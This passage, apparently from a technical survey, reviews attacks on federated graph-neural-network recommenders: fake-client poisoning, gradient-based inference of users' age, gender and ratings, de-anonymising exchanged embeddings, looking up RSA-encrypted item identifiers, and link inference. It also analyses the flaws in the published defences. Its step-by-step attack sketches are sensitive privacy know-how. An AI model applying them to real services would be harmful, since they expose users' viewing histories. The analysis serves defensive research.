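Zhang and colleagues then attacked a two-layer version of FedGNN with 10% fake clients. Its accuracy fell sharply under plain averaging and the median, and the attack did more damage under the median. The fake clients only had to poison the item embeddings, not the graph network's weights, which every client updates. The attack also succeeded when honest clients added privacy noise to their gradients. These experiments show that a graph network doesn't remove the weakness in the item table, but they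 don't measure how well an attacker could promote a chosen item.

Message passing could affect a promotion attack in several ways. On a client's local graph, an item that the user has never rated has no edges. An obscure target has few raters, so it has no edges on most clients' graphs. If the model uses the embedding of such an item unchanged, the poisoned embedding reaches the user at full strength.

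If the model instead averages the item's row with its raters' embeddings, it dilutes the poison. Suppose the target's row is (15, 10) and Ana, whose embedding is (2, 0), is its only rater. An equal average gives (8.5, 5). Ben's score for the target falls from 35 to 18.5, still far above his score of 5 for Q. The attacker could offset the dilution by doubling λ.

Poisoning the target item can also change other recommendations for users who have rated it. The earlier layer without social links averages Ana's own embedding with the mean of her films' embeddings. Her result was (1.75, 0.5), which gives film R a score of 2.5 and an unrated film at (1.5, 0) a score of 2.6. If she has also rated the poisoned item, the mean of her films becomes (6, 4) and her result becomes (4, 2). R then scores 7 and the other film 6, so their order changes even though the attacker altered neither film's embedding.

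LightGCN, a widely used graph recommender, could make this effect stronger. It weights each link by 1/√(n_u × n_i), where n_u is the number of items the user has and n_i is the number of users the item has. An item with one user gets ten times the weight of an item with 100. A poisoned item with few raters would have an outsized influence on them, provided that clients know how many users each item has across the whole graph.

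FedGNN's neighbour exchange, in which a second server matches users who share items, might also be open to attack. A fake client could claim to have rated many popular items and submit any user embedding. The server would then send that embedding to many real users as a neighbour's, and their devices would use it to compute the users' own embeddings. Unlike the attacks on the item table, this attack would not need to change any item's row, so rules that inspect gradients would miss it. The attack follows from the published protocol but has not been tested.

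## 2022–2025: inferring interactions from protected updates

The 2019 calculation recovers ratings from a client's update with a short formula, but it fails if the model is a neural network or the client adds noise to the update. From 2022, researchers attacked such updates by training classifiers on them, or by simulating the client's training and comparing the result with the real update. They tested attacks that infer age, gender and interactions on graph-based recommenders. The most accurate attack, RAIFLE, has results only for a recommender that doesn't use a graph.

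### Age and gender

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022) attacked a recommender with one graph layer, in which each client averages the embeddings of its user's items. The attacker is the server, which follows the protocol but has the age group and gender of 10% of users, who might have shared them willingly or for money. The server turns each of these users' updates into a list of numbers and trains a small neural network to predict an attribute from the list. It then applies the network to everyone else's updates.

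The study measures success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the attacker finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The attack's F1 score for gender was 0.677 on MovieLens-100K and 0.684 on MovieLens-1M. For three age groups, it was 0.528 and 0.522. The gender scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify how it averages F1 over men and women. About 71% of the users in both datasets are men. If the score pools all users, it equals accuracy, and always answering "male" would score about 0.71, more than the attack. The same answer would score only about 0.42 if the scores for men and women are averaged equally.

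The attack also seems not to use a simpler leak. The model takes age and gender as inputs. A user's feature list has a 1 in the position for their gender and a 0 in the other position, and the model multiplies each position by its own column of learned numbers. The column for the other gender therefore has a gradient of zero. Without noise, the server could read the user's gender from the update, just as it can read which items a user has rated. This follows from the published equations, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

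The part of the model that processes user features leaked the most, so the defence adds more Laplace noise to that part and less to the others. The defence was also tested on LightGCN and on neural collaborative filtering, which has no graph. The table shows the results on MovieLens-1M, where Hit@20 is the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top twenty recommendations.

| Recommender | Protection | Hit@20 | Attack F1, age | Attack F1, gender |
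|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | none | 0.082 | 0.550 | 0.728 |
| LightGCN | equal noise | 0.077 | 0.471 | 0.601 |
| LightGCN | adapted noise | 0.080 | 0.450 | 0.585 |
| No graph | none | 0.076 | 0.509 | 0.676 |
| No graph | equal noise | 0.072 | 0.460 | 0.675 |
| No graph | adapted noise | 0.074 | 0.422 | 0.658 |

Without protection, the graph model leaked more than the simpler one, but adding noise also protected it more. The formal privacy guarantee is weak, since the privacy budget is between 30 and 60 for each number. The defence also weakens as the attacker learns more. On MovieLens-100K, the attacker's F1 score for inferring age against the original graph model with adapted noise rose from 0.429 to 0.498 when the server knew the attributes of 30% of users instead of 10%.

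Noise also can't remove one attribute while leaving the rest of a user's tastes intact. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead has each client train a classifier to guess the attribute from the user's embedding, while adjusting the embedding to make the classifier fail. This creates a new leak, because clients upload the classifier's gradients. If the classifier gives a woman a 60% chance of being male and 40% of being female, the errors are 0.6 for "male" and −0.6 for "female". The true answer always has the negative error, and a server can usually recover the signs of the errors from the gradient of the classifier's last layer. *FedAU2* therefore adds randomness inside the classifier to disguise the signs.

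### Separating interactions from random items

In recommenders that learn from clicks or purchases, clients also train on random negative examples, so a changed row doesn't prove that the user chose the item.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the user's items from the negative examples by imitating the client. They trained a local model on a user's data, then trained two more from the same item table but with different starting user embeddings. One of these used the same data, and the other used the data with one item's label reversed. That item's final embedding in the first model was usually closer to its embedding in the model with the correct label. If the server knew all the other labels, this comparison identified the missing one correctly 94–99.9% of the time without a graph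 and 80–91% with LightGCN.

A real server doesn't know the other labels, so the full attack starts from guesses. In the experiments, clients used four random items for each real interaction, and the server knew this ratio. The attack works as follows:

1. The server labels a random fifth of the items as interactions and the rest as negatives. On average, 68% of these labels are correct (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8).
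2. It trains an imitation model on the guessed labels.
3. It compares the imitation's item embeddings with the uploaded ones and keeps the labels of the closest items, equal in number to 20% of the list.
4. It guesses the remaining labels again and repeats the process until it has named a fifth of the items as interactions.

The server predicts about as many items as the user interacted with, so the F1 score is roughly the share of predicted items that are correct. Random guessing scores about 0.20. The table shows the attack's F1 score and the recommender's accuracy at three levels of Gaussian noise added to the uploaded item embeddings. Hit@10 is the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top ten recommendations.

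| Recommender | Dataset | F1, no noise | F1, noise 0.01 | F1, noise 0.1 | Hit@10, no noise | Hit@10, noise 0.01 | Hit@10, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | MovieLens-100K | 0.593 | 0.395 | 0.252 | 0.369 | 0.296 | 0.170 |
| No graph | Steam | 0.671 | 0.333 | 0.220 | 0.665 | 0.452 | 0.222 |
| No graph | Amazon phones | 0.652 | 0.293 | 0.213 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.122 |
| LightGCN | MovieLens-100K | 0.390 | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.407 | 0.366 | 0.314 |
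| LightGCN | Steam | 0.601 | 0.339 | 0.219 | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.512 |
| LightGCN | Amazon phones | 0.433 | 0.264 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.156 |

Without noise, the attack worked on both recommenders but less well on LightGCN, the graph model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that LightGCN's private user embeddings capture more of the user's tastes, leaving less information in the uploaded item embeddings. As evidence, they report that user embeddings changed more during training in LightGCN than in the simpler model. On MovieLens-100K, users with fewer interactions were more exposed. The attack was more accurate in most cases when the attacker knew which items were in the most popular tenth.

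These scores are well below the figure of over 90% that *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports for the attack. That figure is similar to the results of the preliminary experiment, in which the server already knew every label but one.

Ben Mokhtar, Simonet-Boulogne and colleagues (2023) describe the Community Inference Attack, in which an attacker, such as the server, chooses a set of items and looks for the users interested in them. This is a simpler goal than recovering each user's list of interactions. The attack needs little computing power and applies to both federated and peer-to-peer recommenders.

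### Noise and limits on item embeddings

Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise stops the attack only if it makes recommendations much worse. Their results for the recommender without a graph support this. Noise of 0.01 lowered its Hit@10 by 20–32%, and the attack still did much better than random guessing. With noise of 0.1, the attack was close to random, but Hit@10 fell by 44–67%.

Noise reduced LightGCN's recommendation accuracy much less. Noise of 0.01 reduced the attack's score on Steam from 0.601 to 0.339 and lowered Hit@10 by less than 1%. Noise of 0.1 brought the attack close to random on all three datasets, but lowered Hit@10 by 13–26%. Clients didn't clip their embeddings before adding noise, so neither amount corresponds to a privacy budget.

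As an alternative, Yuan and colleagues add a penalty to the client's training error:

total error = recommendation error + μ × ‖ new item embeddings − downloaded item embeddings ‖

The penalty discourages the client from changing the shared item embeddings, so the client fits the user's tastes mainly by adjusting the private user embedding. A larger μ strengthens the penalty. The next table shows the setting at which the attack did worst in each case.

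| Recommender | Dataset | μ | Attack F1 | Change in Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | MovieLens-100K | 0.4 | 0.214 | +1% |
| No graph | Steam | 1.0 | 0.206 | −10% |
| No graph | Amazon phones | 0.7 | 0.308 | −2% |
| LightGCN | MovieLens-100K | 1.0 | 0.174 | −5% |
| LightGCN | Steam | 1.0 | 0.225 | −21% |
| LightGCN | Amazon phones | 0.1 | 0.228 | +7% |

The paper states that the penalty reduced the attack to random guessing in every case, but on the Amazon data without a graph, the attack's score never fell below 0.308. A stronger penalty didn't always protect users better. With LightGCN on the same data, raising μ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the score from 0.228 to 0.331.

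### RAIFLE fits the interactions to the update

Yuan and colleagues' attack throws away many guesses and tries again at random. RAIFLE, which Pham and colleagues published in 2025, instead calculates how to improve each guess. It lets every unknown interaction take any value, such as 0.3, instead of only 0 or 1. The server then simulates the client's training with these values and adjusts them to minimise

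‖ real update − simulated update ‖²

Suppose the server has Ana's embedding, (2, 0), and the score of 0.4 that the model gave an item before she clicked it. The correct label is 1, so the error is 0.6 and her gradient for the item, leaving out constants, is 0.6 × (2, 0) = (1.2, 0). If the server guesses the label *r*, its simulated gradient is (*r* − 0.4) × (2, 0), and the squared distance from her actual gradient is 4 × (1 − *r*)². It is 4 for a guess of 0, 1 for a guess of 0.5, and 0 for the correct guess of 1. The server can use the slope of this curve at any guess to decide whether to raise or lower *r*.

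Pham and colleagues prove that the problem is convex if the simulated update changes at a constant rate as each guessed interaction changes. In a convex problem, the distance has no false low points where the search could get stuck. The answer is unique only if each interaction also has a distinguishable effect on the update, which requires at least as many uploaded numbers as unknown interactions.

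The theorem doesn't cover the recommender experiment, where the client takes many training steps on a neural network and the server has to estimate the user's private embedding as well as the interactions. Even in Ana's one-step example, the gradient multiplies the error by her embedding, so the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex when her embedding and interactions are both unknown.

The attack still recovered the interactions almost perfectly from neural collaborative filtering. The average AUC, the chance that a random interaction scores higher than a random negative example, was 0.998 on MovieLens-100K and 0.960 on Steam. The median was 1.000 on both, so the lower average on Steam comes from a minority of users. Each test covered one round of local training on a client, starting from a freshly randomised model, so the results don't show how well the attack works late in training,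 when updates may be smaller.

Pham and colleagues also compare F1 scores with those that Yuan and colleagues reported:

| Attack | Penalty on item embeddings | MovieLens-100K | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | no | 0.593 | 0.671 |
| RAIFLE | no | 0.983 | 0.923 |
| Yuan and colleagues | μ = 1 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| RAIFLE | μ = 1 | 0.382 | 0.316 |

The Steam results aren't directly comparable because Yuan and colleagues used 3,753 users with an average of 31 interactions each, while Pham and colleagues used 12,393 users with an average of 10. On MovieLens-100K, both used the same 943 users, and RAIFLE has a clear advantage without the penalty.

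RAIFLE's advantage over the earlier attack is less certain when the penalty is used. RAIFLE counts every item that scores above 0.5 as an interaction, so it can label more than a fifth of the items as interactions. Because there are four negatives for each interaction, labelling every item as an interaction would give a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.33. RAIFLE's F1 score is lower than that on Steam, at 0.316, and only slightly higher on MovieLens-100K, at 0.382. The penalty may therefore have protected users from RAIFLE better than the comparison with the earlier attack suggests.

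### How much noise RAIFLE can overcome

Pham and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the updates. They chose the noise level on the assumption that any two possible uploads differ by at most 0.1 in L2 norm. The second column below is calculated from their settings.

| ε for one upload | Noise on each number | AUC, MovieLens-100K | AUC, Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
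| 100 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.50 is random guessing. At ε = 500, a typical budget in practice, the attack still worked well on Steam.

Pham and colleagues didn't measure recommendation accuracy in this test, but Yuan and colleagues used a similar model and training settings, so their results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy would fall with noise of 0.01. On MovieLens-100K without a graph, this noise would bring RAIFLE close to random guessing and lower Hit@10 by about 20%. On Steam, accuracy would fall by about a third and the attack would still have an AUC of 0.72, although the two studies used different Steam datasets. The same noise reduced LightGCN's accuracy far less, but nobody has measured how much it would hinder RAIFLE against LightGCN.

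CiCo-MIA, a 2026 successor to the earlier attack, uses interaction data from several clients to build a better imitation of the recommender. According to He and colleagues, it kept about 30% of its original performance when clients added local noise.

### Altered item features and secure aggregation

RAIFLE's full version needs a malicious server that alters the items before sending them to clients. In a simple model, each weight multiplies one item feature, such as price or length. If the server sets a feature to zero for every item except one, only that item can change the feature's weight. A change in the weight then shows how the user responded to that item. Clients could easily notice the zeros, so the server can instead replace the features with random noise, which gives each item a distinctive effect on the update.

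Pham and colleagues tested this on systems that learn to rank search results. In one test with a small neural network, they raised the AUC from 0.53 to 1.00 by using random features. They didn't alter anything in the recommender test, because each item there already has its own row in the update.

A malicious server can also use altered features to get around secure aggregation. It sends useful features to one target user and zeros to everyone else, so the other users contribute nothing to the relevant weights, and the sum of all updates to those weights equals the target's update. In a ranking test with 1,000 participants, RAIFLE still had an AUC of 1.00.

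Noise from the other participants restores some protection because it remains in the sum. With ε = 500 for each user and a simple linear model, the AUC was 0.75 with 10 participants, 0.60 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000.

This method of isolating one user wouldn't transfer directly to a shared embedding table. In a dot-product recommender, an item's gradient is the prediction error times the user's embedding, so it generally isn't zero even if the server sends an all-zero item embedding. Other users' updates would therefore remain in the sum for any item they trained on. The ranking result still shows a weakness in secure aggregation when the server can choose each client's inputs.

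### What a fair test on a graph model would need

Pham and colleagues left out the graph model because they found that Yuan and colleagues' paper didn't fully specify how to protect the graph. Yuan and colleagues say that each client uses only its own local graph, but LightGCN's weights depend on how many users have interacted with each item, which a client can't learn from that graph. The tested model also has no neighbour exchange.

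A fair test of RAIFLE on a graph model would have to specify which neighbours each client uses, where their embeddings come from and what the server knows about them. The simulation would also have to change, because interactions are both the labels that the model tries to predict and the edges that determine which items it averages. RAIFLE would have to give each possible edge a value between 0 and 1 and adjust it together with the label. The simulated update would then generally not change at a constant rate as these values change, so the convexity theorem wouldn't apply.

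This could make the attack harder, because neighbours' embeddings could add unknowns, or easier, because the graph could provide clues. For example, if clients leave negative examples out of their local graphs, the gradients could reveal which items are negatives, as with FeSoG's pseudo items.

The test should also attack a partly trained model and include the decoys, clipping and noise that the system would actually use. Recommendation accuracy should be measured in the same runs, so that readers can see how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in attack success. Results for clients that take part only once or twice would be especially useful for judging the risk on a large service.

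No test of this kind appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest evidence comes from graph networks used for other tasks. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) recovered graphs and their node features exactly from gradients, using data on molecules, citations and social networks. The attack covers graph attention networks, the type FedGNN uses. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) studies membership inference by a client that intercepts other clients' gradients. A recommender's server has an advantage over both attackers because it already has the item embeddings and mainly needs to find which items are in the user's graph.

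## 2023–2026: what exchanged neighbours reveal about the graph

Participants in a neighbour exchange receive embeddings without names, but in 2023 Mai and Pang showed that fake users could be used to recover the names. Their paper, *Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network for Recommender System*, describes the attack and a defence called VerFedGNN. Their tests involved companies as parties, but the protocol of FedPerGNN, which runs on personal devices, has a similar weakness.

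### Naming the anonymous embeddings

The attack concerns parties that serve the same users but offer different items. Suppose a bookshop and a film service train a recommender together, and the film service wants to keep its customers' viewing private. Mai and Pang adapted FedPerGNN's exchange to this setting. Each party sends a server its item embeddings and the encrypted identifiers of the users who rated each item. The server matches the users and gives the bookshop the embeddings, but not the titles, of the films that the bookshop's customers have rated.

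For Ana, who has rated films P and Q, the bookshop receives (2, 0) and (1, 2). To find out which films these are, it registers fake users with both services, and each fake user rates exactly one film. The exchange returns a single embedding for each fake user, so the bookshop knows which film it belongs to. It then compares each anonymous embedding e_i in Ana's neighbourhood with the labelled ones:

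inferred item = the item j, among those rated by fake users, with the smallest ‖ e_j − e_i ‖₁

Ana's first embedding is at distance 0 from film P and |1 − 2| + |2 − 0| = 3 from film Q, so it belongs to P.

Mai and Pang ran the attack on MovieLens-1M with a graph convolutional network and varied the share of items that the fake users had rated. They also attacked VerFedGNN and FedSage+, in which a trained generator produces the missing neighbours.

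| Items rated by fake users | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | FedPerGNN | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 20% | FedSage+ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20% | VerFedGNN | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | FedPerGNN | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 50% | FedSage+ | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 50% | VerFedGNN | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 80% | FedPerGNN | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 80% | FedSage+ | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
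| 80% | VerFedGNN | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Against FedPerGNN's exchange, the attack identified items without error and found almost exactly the share of items that the fake users had rated. The formula would misidentify the embedding of any item that no fake user had rated, so the experiment presumably counted only exact matches. Exact matches are possible because honest and fake users receive identical copies of an item's embedding.

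An attacker could label all 3,706 films in MovieLens-1M with 12 fake users, instead of one per film, by having a different combination of them rate each film. Twelve users allow 4,095 combinations. An embedding returned only for fake users 1, 4 and 9 would then belong to the one film rated by exactly those three. However, each fake user would have to rate about half the catalogue, which the film service might notice. This is a calculation that has not been tested as an attack.

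### A fake client among personal devices

In FedPerGNN itself, each client holds one user's data, and the exchange returns embeddings of other users, not of items. The fake-user attack must be adapted to work here. Nobody appears to have tested the adapted attack, but it follows from the published protocol.

Suppose a fake client claims film R as its only item. The second server returns the embeddings of everyone who has rated R, including Ben's, (1, 2). The 2021 design doesn't reveal which items each neighbour shares with the user, but when a client claims only one item, every neighbour must have rated it. An average film in MovieLens-1M has 270 ratings, so the fake client would learn of about 270 interactions, though not whose they are.

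A second fake client claims only film Q and receives (2, 0) and (1, 2). The embedding (1, 2) also came back for R, so the same person has rated both films. Real embeddings have 256 numbers, so two users are very unlikely to have identical ones. With one fake client per film, the attacker could put together every user's complete list of films, but still wouldn't know the users' names.

The 2022 version makes this much easier because it connects each neighbour to the items they share with the user. A single fake client could claim to have rated every item in the catalogue and learn who has rated what. In *Supplementary Information for “A Federated Graph Neural Network Framework for Privacy-Preserving Personalization”*, Wu, Wu and colleagues limit each user to 10,000 neighbours on MovieLens-1M, but that dataset has only 6,040 users, so the limit excludes no one. With the same limit on MovieLens-10M,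 which has 69,878 users, an attacker would need at least seven fake clients to cover everyone.

On MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, Wu and colleagues plot the number of neighbours per user on a scale that starts at 600. Even an honest client would therefore receive the embeddings of most other users.

An attacker would need to know a few of Ana's films, perhaps from public reviews, to find her profile. About 4.5% of MovieLens-1M users have rated an average film. If people chose films independently, an average of about 0.5 other users would have rated the same three such films, and 0.02 would have rated the same four. Real tastes overlap, so the attacker might need to know a few more. The profile would give them the rest of her list, and they could use her embedding to predict her ratings.

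Simple countermeasures would not help much. The second server could refuse clients with fewer than 20 items, but a fake client could fill its list with made-up identifiers that match nobody. The server couldn't detect this because it isn't supposed to be able to read the identifiers. Users could add noise to their embeddings before uploading them, but all recipients would get the same noisy copy and could still match it.

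### Looking up encrypted item identifiers

The second server might not need fake clients. The matching relies on equal identifiers having equal ciphertexts, so anyone with the public key can encrypt every identifier in the catalogue and compare the results with the ciphertexts that users upload.

RSA, the method in FedPerGNN, raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by a large public number. In a toy version, the power is 3 and the public number is 33. Suppose films P, Q, R and S have the identifiers 2, 4, 5 and 7:

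| Film | Identifier | Cube | Ciphertext (remainder after dividing by 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 64 | 31 |
| R | 5 | 125 | 26 |
| S | 7 | 343 | 13 |

Ana's device uploads 8 and 31. The second server can compute this table from public information and see that she has rated P and Q. Larger numbers make the encryption harder to reverse, but they don't prevent the lookup, because the server only needs to encrypt. A laptop could encrypt all the item identifiers in Epinions in well under a minute.

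Random padding would prevent such lookups, but it would also prevent the matching. Wu and colleagues noted in 2021 that a server couldn't match identifiers protected by many salted methods, which mix in extra data. They also wrote that the second server need not be trusted, because it can't decrypt the identifiers without the private key. But the lookup doesn't use the private key, so the server could read users' lists without colluding with the recommendation server.

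The 2022 version avoids the problem by assuming that the second server is trusted, but it repeats the argument about the private key. Wu and colleagues' accompanying pseudocode has no step to prevent the lookup. Every client receives the public key, so if the second server did not already have the key, it could register one account to get it.

Replacing the public key with a secret shared by all clients would have the same weakness, since any fake client would know the secret. Even without a fake client, the second server could count how many users uploaded each ciphertext and compare the counts with the items' public popularity. A later section covers cryptographic protocols that could replace the exchange.

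### VerFedGNN sends sums

VerFedGNN prevents exact matching by not sending individual item embeddings. For each shared user, the film service adds up the embeddings of the films that user has rated. Without the network's weights, Ana's sum is (2, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 2). The sums form a table X with one row per user.

A graph convolutional network also needs to know how many items each user has rated across all the parties. Sharing that number would reveal how active Ana is elsewhere, so each party estimates it from its own data. If the film service offers a quarter of all the items and Ana has rated five of its films, the service estimates she has rated 20 items in total.

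The sum still exposes a user who has rated only one film. The film service therefore multiplies X by a random matrix Φ, which has q rows and one column per user. Its entries come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/q. The service sends Y, and the bookshop, which also knows Φ, uses it to estimate X:

Y = Φ X

X̂ = Φᵀ Y

Each row of the estimate is roughly that user's own sum plus small random amounts of every other user's sum. For m users, Mai and Pang prove that the expected squared error is (m + 1)/q times the squared size of the table X. In their main experiments, q was a fifth of the number of users, so the squared error was about five times the table's squared size.

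The recommendations stayed accurate despite this error. On MovieLens-1M with a graph convolutional network, VerFedGNN's root mean square error was 0.915, compared with 0.911 for the centralised version and 0.928 for FedPerGNN. With q at 1% of the number of users, the error rose by about 0.5%. Accurate recommendations seem to have required little precise information about neighbours.

VerFedGNN also protects the gradients that parties send to the server. Users who have rated the same items have similar gradients, so a party could compare honest users' gradients with those of its fake users. VerFedGNN therefore uses ternary quantisation, which replaces each number x in a gradient with −r, 0 or r. With probability |x|/r, the party sends r if x is positive or −r if x is negative. Otherwise it sends 0. If r = 3, a value of 0.3 becomes 3 with probability 10% and 0 with probability 90%, so its average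 is still 0.3.

The method harmed accuracy less than the noise it replaced did. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the error on MovieLens-1M was 0.959.

This defence does not transfer directly to phones. A company can add up the embeddings of many items before sending anything, but a phone in FedPerGNN uploads only its own user's embedding and has nothing to add to it. VerFedGNN also sends a lot of data, with each party exchanging 661 megabytes per iteration in a test with about two million Yelp users.

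### What the proofs cover

Mai and Pang prove that if 2q is at most m + 1, a recipient can't solve Y = ΦX for the exact value of any entry in X. The result assumes that the recipient knows nothing else about X, and it doesn't rule out a close estimate.

Extra knowledge can let the recipient solve for X exactly. In an example with four users and q = 2, the columns of Φ are (1, 2) for Ana, (2, 1) for Ben, (1, −1) for Carla and (0, 1) for Dan, and the bookshop receives (3, 6) for one column of X. These numbers fit a value of 3 for Ana and 0 for everyone else, but they also fit 1.5 for Ben, 4.5 for Dan and 0 for the other two. If the bookshop knows that only one of the four has rated any films, the answer must be 3 for Ana. More generally, if most shared users have rated nothing at one of the companies, the recipient may be able to find the few non-zero rows.

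In a second proof, Mai and Pang show that even after a recipient has recovered a user's sum, working out which items it contains is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Small cases can still be easy. If Ana has rated three films from a catalogue of 1,000, a computer can try all of the about 166 million combinations.

The guarantee for the quantised gradients uses a form of differential privacy with a second parameter, δ:

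Pr[ M(x) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(x′) ∈ S ] + δ

VerFedGNN's differential privacy guarantee has ε = 0 and δ = 1/r. This ε is the strictest possible, but with r = 3, any outcome may be up to 33 percentage points more likely under one input than another. A procedure that published a user's complete record with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise would meet the same guarantee. This is why designers normally choose a tiny δ.

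The experiments also don't meet the condition for the stated guarantee, which holds if the absolute differences between two gradients, summed over all their numbers, total at most 1. The parties only limited each number to between −0.5 and 0.5, so every number could differ by 1 and the total could be larger. Mai and Pang state that the guarantee still holds, but a small example contradicts this claim.

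In the tests, each user's embedding has six numbers. If all six gradients are 0.5, each becomes 3 with probability 1/6, so the chance that at least one becomes 3 is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. If all six are −0.5, that chance is zero. The difference of about 67 percentage points is twice the stated limit, and a complete gradient contains thousands of such rows. The privacy budget stated for FedGNN had a similar problem.

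### A limited test of the defence

The very low attack scores against VerFedGNN are weaker evidence than they appear. Since the recipient gets sums, the attacker has to find a set of items that adds up to each sum. Mai and Pang limited the attack to at most three items per user at each party to keep the calculation manageable. The average MovieLens-1M user has rated 166 films, so unless the catalogue is split among dozens of parties, most users will have rated more than three at each.

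They also ran the attack without the random projection, with fake users covering half the items. GGNN is another type of graph network.

| Dataset | Network | F1 with projection | F1 without projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Graph convolutional | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| MovieLens-1M | GGNN | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| BookCrossing | Graph convolutional | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| BookCrossing | GGNN | 0.004 | 0.031 |

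The attack scored almost as low without the projection, so summing the embeddings and limiting the search to three items account for most of the low scores. The projection made more difference on BookCrossing, where users have fewer ratings and the three-item limit matters less. An attack that searched for larger sets would be a better test.

The test on gradients has a similar problem. Quantisation reduced the attack's F1 score to at most 0.007 against VerFedGNN, but the attack hardly worked against the other two systems either, scoring at most 0.025.

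### Inferring links from the model's outputs

Researchers have also inferred links in federated graph networks that don't exchange neighbours' embeddings. In the main studies, a few clients each hold part of a large graph and train a model to sort its nodes into classes, such as papers into research topics. The model outputs class probabilities for each node. Connected nodes tend to have similar outputs because the network averages over neighbours.

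*Double Whammy* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity in an attack called DMan4Rec, where "Rec" stands for reconstruction, not recommendation. A malicious client changes the features of its own nodes so that the shared model gives connected nodes more similar outputs and unconnected nodes less similar ones. After training, the client queries the model about pairs of nodes. It calculates eight distances between each pair's outputs, along with other measures, and feeds them to a classifier that predicts whether the nodes are linked.

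Chen and colleagues tested DMan4Rec on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and two networks of Amazon products, with three types of graph neural network. The AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.997. The same kind of attack without altered features scored between 0.85 and 0.98, so most of the information came from simply querying the model. They also added noise to the model as a defence on one of the Amazon networks. This reduced the attack's performance by at most 12% and made the model less accurate.

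In a more disruptive attack from 2026, a malicious client damages what the model has learned about one node and watches which other nodes are affected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks*, call it GALIA. It works as follows:

1. When training has almost finished, the attacker records the model's outputs for a set of target nodes.
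2. For 40 epochs, it uploads updates that increase the model's error on a chosen node.
3. It queries the target nodes again and measures how much their outputs have changed. A large change suggests a link to the chosen node.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack with five clients, one of them malicious, on three citation networks, a network of papers and authors (DBLP), and a network of films, actors and directors (IMDB). The chosen node has no links in the attacker's own data, so the attack looks for its links in other clients' data. This requires the clients' graphs to overlap, and the experiments used an overlap rate of 0.3. The table gives the range of results over the five datasets and three types of graph neural network.

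| Defence at the server | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87–95% | 89–99% |
| FoolsGold | 79–86% | 81–90% |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with a trusted reference | 69–79% | 69–81% |
| FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates deviate from predictions | 62–70% | 64–73% |

These scores supposedly require the right distance, so that a neighbour's neighbour doesn't count as a direct link. Another result makes this hard to believe. On Cora, the size of the change separated direct neighbours from unconnected nodes with an AUC of 0.98, but from nodes two steps away with an AUC of only 0.72. The attack is also easy to notice because, without a defence, the model's training accuracy fell from about 95% to 71% during the attack and afterwards recovered only to about 84%.

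*Who Owns This Sample* adds an attack that tries to infer which client holds a particular node. A malicious client reconstructs an approximate graph for each other client from intercepted gradients, then assigns the node to the client whose reconstructed nodes are most similar to it.

### How closely these settings resemble a recommender

None of these three studies attacks a recommender. Their settings are closest to a group of companies that each hold a large graph. Chen and colleagues give the example of competing shops on Amazon that want to learn about each other's products. But the links in their Amazon data connect products to other products, not people to products as in a user-item graph. The DBLP and IMDB graphs used to test GALIA are more like user-item graphs because they also link different kinds of nodes. GALIA was somewhat less accurate on them than on the citation networks.

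In a recommender on personal devices, each client holds one user's data, and a fake client is one of thousands instead of one of five. GALIA's attacker would therefore have much less influence on the shared model. Both link attacks also need outputs for nodes that belong to other clients. A client in FedGNN can calculate predictions for its own user, but the system gives it no way to request another user's.

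FeSoG is an exception because every client downloads the embeddings of all users. Friends' embeddings may become more alike during training, since the same prediction errors change both. A curious client could calculate distances between the embeddings, much as DMan4Rec does with class probabilities, and guess who is friends with whom. It could test the method on its own user's friends. Nobody appears to have tried this, and friends might be hard to distinguish from users with similar tastes.

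## 2023: poisoning through the privacy mechanism itself

FeSoG's clients hide what their users have rated by adding pseudo items and noise to their updates. In 2023, Marco Arazzi, Mauro Conti, Antonino Nocera and Stjepan Picek showed how malicious clients could exploit both measures. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* is the most direct test of poisoning against a federated social recommender built on a graph neural network.

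They argue that because the client picks the pseudo items and makes up their ratings, the server can't tell whether this training data was invented honestly or maliciously. Clipping and noise then make malicious uploads look more like honest ones.

The attacker knows only the data on the clients they control and doesn't know how the server combines updates. The attack can either make predictions worse for everyone or force chosen ratings on a single user.

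### Training false embeddings

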